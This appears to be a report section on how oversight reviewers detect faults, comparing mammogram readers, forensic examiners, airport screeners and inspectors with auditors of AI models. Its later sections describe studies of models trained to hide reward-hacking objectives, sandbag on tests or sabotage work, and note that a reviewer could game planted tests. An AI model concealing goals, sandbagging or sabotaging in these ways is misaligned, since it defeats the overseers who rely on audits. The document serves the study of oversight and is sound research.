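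The change made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the 596,642 women whose readers used opposite orders and in 0.87% of the 597,505 whose readers used the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the interval excludes a gain that large. Copying can't explain the lack of a difference, because the rates were also 0.88% and 0.87% at the 16 centres where second readers were blinded.

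The remedy seems to have failed because the readers weren't getting worse at finding cancers as they worked through a batch. They were about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). Over the same 40 cases, the share of women they recalled fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. They raised fewer false alarms without finding fewer cancers, so if anything they became better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it.

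By contrast, the testers who answered Claude Code's permission prompts refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Mammogram readers have to read at least 5,000 cases a year, and a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes. A company should check whether its reviewers' detection falls during a shift before it rearranges their queues. Changing the order also leaves both readers with the same knowledge, so it offers no protection against a fault that neither would recognise.

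### Revealing information in stages

Sometimes a reviewer needs information that could also mislead them. Forensic scientists have developed a procedure for such cases called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners first receive the most objective and relevant information, along with whatever is least likely to bias them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies the letter forms in a disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

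*Biased and Biasing* explains that examiners who start with the suspect tend to reason backwards, letting the suspect's features determine what they find in the evidence. The FBI's laboratory moved towards a more linear approach partly because of such circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, where it identified the wrong man.

A firearms case in Rhode Island, described by Scientific American, shows how such reasoning can lead people to miss clear contrary evidence. Examiners saw that a few marks on two cartridge cases lined up and concluded that the same gun had fired both. They overlooked a difference between rounded and square corners that should have ruled out a match immediately. Other examiners then checked the work without blinding, which compounded the error. Like the chess players who kept looking at the smothered mate, the examiners found what fitted their first idea. But this is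 one case, and it became known only because an outside expert found the mistake.

In AI oversight, a reviewer could read an agent's transcript and write down what the agent did before seeing the agent's own summary, the results of automatic tests or the score from a monitoring program. Most people who missed a silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were confident in code that had passed its check. They might have looked harder if they had written down their own concerns before seeing the check's result. This would take longer, and it would work only against misleading ideas that come from the case file. It would not remove the expectations of a veteran who has seen the same harmless error two hundred times, because those come from experience.

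### Planted threats at airports

Planting faults in ordinary work shows how reviewers perform when they don't know they are being tested. Undark (2026) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock samples with known answers into its routine casework, although some practitioners had thought it practically impossible to hide such tests from examiners. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues describe a similar programme in the Netherlands in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*. In 2015 and 2016, the police submitted 21 cartridge-case tests to the national forensic institute as if they were real cases.

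Airports use planted items for training as well. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately shows that the threat was fake. Many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly results are too low must take more training.

There is some evidence that it works. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways, and the performance data are classified. Fake threats can also look unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray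 Baggage Screening?*, warn that visual glitches and implausible scenarios could make the method less effective. An AI reviewer could similarly learn to recognise planted transcripts by their stilted user messages, and score well without getting better at finding real faults.

The effect of planted targets is clearer in Becker and colleagues' own experiments, in which students searched screens of letters for a target that appeared on only 10% of them. In the first experiment, the target was a T among Ls. When the researchers added 50 screens that all contained a T, and gave feedback on each, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, and false alarms stayed at around 1 or 2%.

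In the second experiment, 160 students searched for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. The researchers varied the mix of Ts and Os among the planted targets. The table shows the average gain in hit rate on ordinary screens, divided by the standard deviation of that gain across students.

| Share of planted targets that were of this type | Gain in finding this type |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
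| 50% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 0% | −0.16 |

Planting one type of target therefore did not help with the other. The estimate for the type that was never planted is slightly negative, and its 95% confidence interval, about −0.40 to 0.08, allows for a modest harm but rules out a large benefit.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests this happened because planted targets changed where the students looked without making their search more thorough. The students looked first at letters that resembled the frequently planted target. When there was no target, they looked at about the same number of letters as before, 16.8 out of 24 compared with 16.5.

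A company that plants only known failures should expect its overseers to get better at finding those. They will probably do worse on new kinds than you would expect from the table, because the students knew that an O was a target even when the researchers never planted one, whereas an overseer has no such description of a new kind of failure. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting varied items, such as guns, knives and bombs, might prepare people to spot weapons in general. They did not test this, and searching for letters on a screen is very different from reviewing transcripts.

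### Hidden objectives in AI models

Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI model. To test auditors, researchers have one team train a fault into a model and another team, which does not know what the fault is, try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version of this test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a secret objective related to reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

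This is encouraging evidence that skilled people can find a fault that nobody has described to them. But with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The game also included no sound models, so it could not show how often the teams would have reported a fault in one, and it did not compare veterans with newcomers. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why such comparisons are hard. People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, and recruiting enough expert auditors for reliable statistics is nearly impossible.

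Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When many agents investigated in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents did not have years of auditing experience, so auditors can evidently fixate without it.

Later games included sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), three or four auditors examined five models, two of which had been made to hide their abilities during tests. The three sound models had harmless oddities meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one faulty model and accused all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they got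 two right. The auditors knew what kind of fault to look for but could not tell it from other strange behaviour.

In January 2026, an auditor did much better on an easier version of the test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits then classified all five models correctly in the two hours allowed. Random guessing would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

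The automated agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, but the agent lost it when summarising thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" were particularly useful, which suggests that reviewers benefit from a category for behaviour that is merely strange.

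This is the best demonstration so far of an experienced AI overseer at work, but no newcomer reviewed the same transcripts for comparison. The researcher also knew to look for sabotage, and the saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions outright.

### Holding back whole kinds of failure

To find out whether practice on planted failures helps or harms detection of new kinds, a developer would have to leave some kinds out of the practice. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar with auditing tools. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, and refined the tools on only six kinds. That left eight for checking whether the tools worked on behaviours that had not shaped their design.

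A version for people could use six kinds of failure, such as leaking data, deleting files and lying about test results. The developer would randomly divide reviewers into three groups. For three months, Group A would find plants of kinds 1 to 3 in its ordinary work, with feedback, Group B would find plants of kinds 4 to 6, and Group C would find none. All three would then review the same transcripts, which would contain every kind of failure as well as sound work. The results might look like this:

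| Group (invented figures) | Kinds planted during practice | Hit rate on kinds 1–3 | Hit rate on kinds 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 80% | 35% |
| B | 4–6 | 45% | 70% |
| C | None | 55% | 45% |

Here, practice raises detection of the planted kinds of failure by 25 percentage points and lowers detection of the other kinds by 10. Differences in difficulty between the sets can't produce this pattern, because each set is planted for one group and left out for the other. If false alarms rose equally in Groups A and B, some of the gain would come from overseers being more willing to object.

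The developer would have to check beforehand which kinds of failure each reviewer already knew, keep the reviewers from discussing the planted failures, and find new kinds for any later test. People from outside the team should write some of the failures, so that the test isn't limited to those the veterans would think of. Even then, the test would cover only failures that somebody has imagined, and few people had imagined emergent misalignment before its discovery.

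### Training with unpredictable events

Pilots face a related problem, because a real emergency may not resemble the ones they practised. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites Landman and colleagues (2018) for the idea that pilots should train in a simulator on varied, unpredictable scenarios. Such training might weaken the startle response to unexpected events in flight. The idea also fits Hatano and Inagaki's suggestion that varied material forces people to adapt their methods.

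Unpredictable training for AI overseers could vary the kind of fault, where it appears and whether there is one at all, so that no routine works every time. But a pilot startled by a sudden roll already knows that something has happened and has to work out why and respond, while an overseer reading a fluent, plausible transcript may never be startled. Unpredictable training is therefore more likely to help overseers drop a wrong explanation than to help them notice a subtle fault. The review also calls for research on how pilots' expertise and experience affect their reactions, so it gives no reason to assume that veterans and newcomers would benefit equally.

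### Longer checklists and unlisted faults

In late 2003, Florida began to replace its restaurant inspectors' 55-item paper form with handheld computers that reminded them of about 1,000 specific violations and explained each one. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) used this change to find out how much inspectors had been missing.

To separate better inspection from dirtier kitchens, Jin and Lee looked at the first inspection with the new device. A restaurant that didn't expect the device would have cleaned as much as before, so a sudden rise in recorded violations must come from better inspection. They rose by 11.3%. Each further inspection with the device brought 5.4% fewer violations, probably in part because restaurants had begun to clean more. Jin and Lee estimate that permanent use of the device lowers the chance of a restaurant-linked outbreak of food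 poisoning in a county in any 15-day period by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 4.5%.

The districts adopted the devices on fixed dates in early 2004, and inspectors did not save them for restaurants with bad records, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. However, the device also gave inspectors easy access to past reports, so the longer list may not explain the whole effect. Jin and Lee's model does not distinguish violations that inspectors overlook from those they see and leave out, so the list might have helped inspectors notice more or made it harder for them to justify leaving things out.

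The count included only violations on the list, so the 11% doesn't show whether a checklist helps with anything else. It might, because an inspector who has to check behind the fridge for a listed problem may see an unlisted one there, and a written list leaves less to remember. The fall in outbreaks hints at wider benefits, since unlisted problems can cause food poisoning too, but the listed violations could account for the whole fall. A checklist could also make people miss unlisted problems, because someone who has ticked every box may feel finished. The radiologists who found the breast mass when it was on their checklist had the advantage of seeing it named, and most AI safety benchmarks name only risks that people already understand.

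Sheshadri and colleagues ran a closer test, using an AI agent as the auditor. In some runs, they gave it summaries from Petri, an automated tool whose standard instructions focus on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many about sabotage. With the summaries, the agent more often discovered that a model gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them). But it less often discovered that a model secretly withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). Overall, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri.

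The same set of summaries helped with some faults and drew attention away from others. The agent also mistook a model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation for flattery, even though Petri's summaries described the behaviour directly. A human reviewer whose form had a category for flattery but none for other odd behaviour could easily make the same mistake. However, people may react differently from an AI agent, and Petri's summaries contained findings as well as a choice of topics.

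Researchers could test checklists on human reviewers by planting faults that aren't on the list, some next to something the list tells reviewers to check and others far from anything on it. If a checklist helps by making reviewers look in more places, those who use it should find more of the nearby faults than those who don't. If it also makes them stop early, they should find fewer of the distant ones. A third group could read each transcript and note anything strange before seeing the checklist. This would take longer, so a fair comparison would give every group the same total time.
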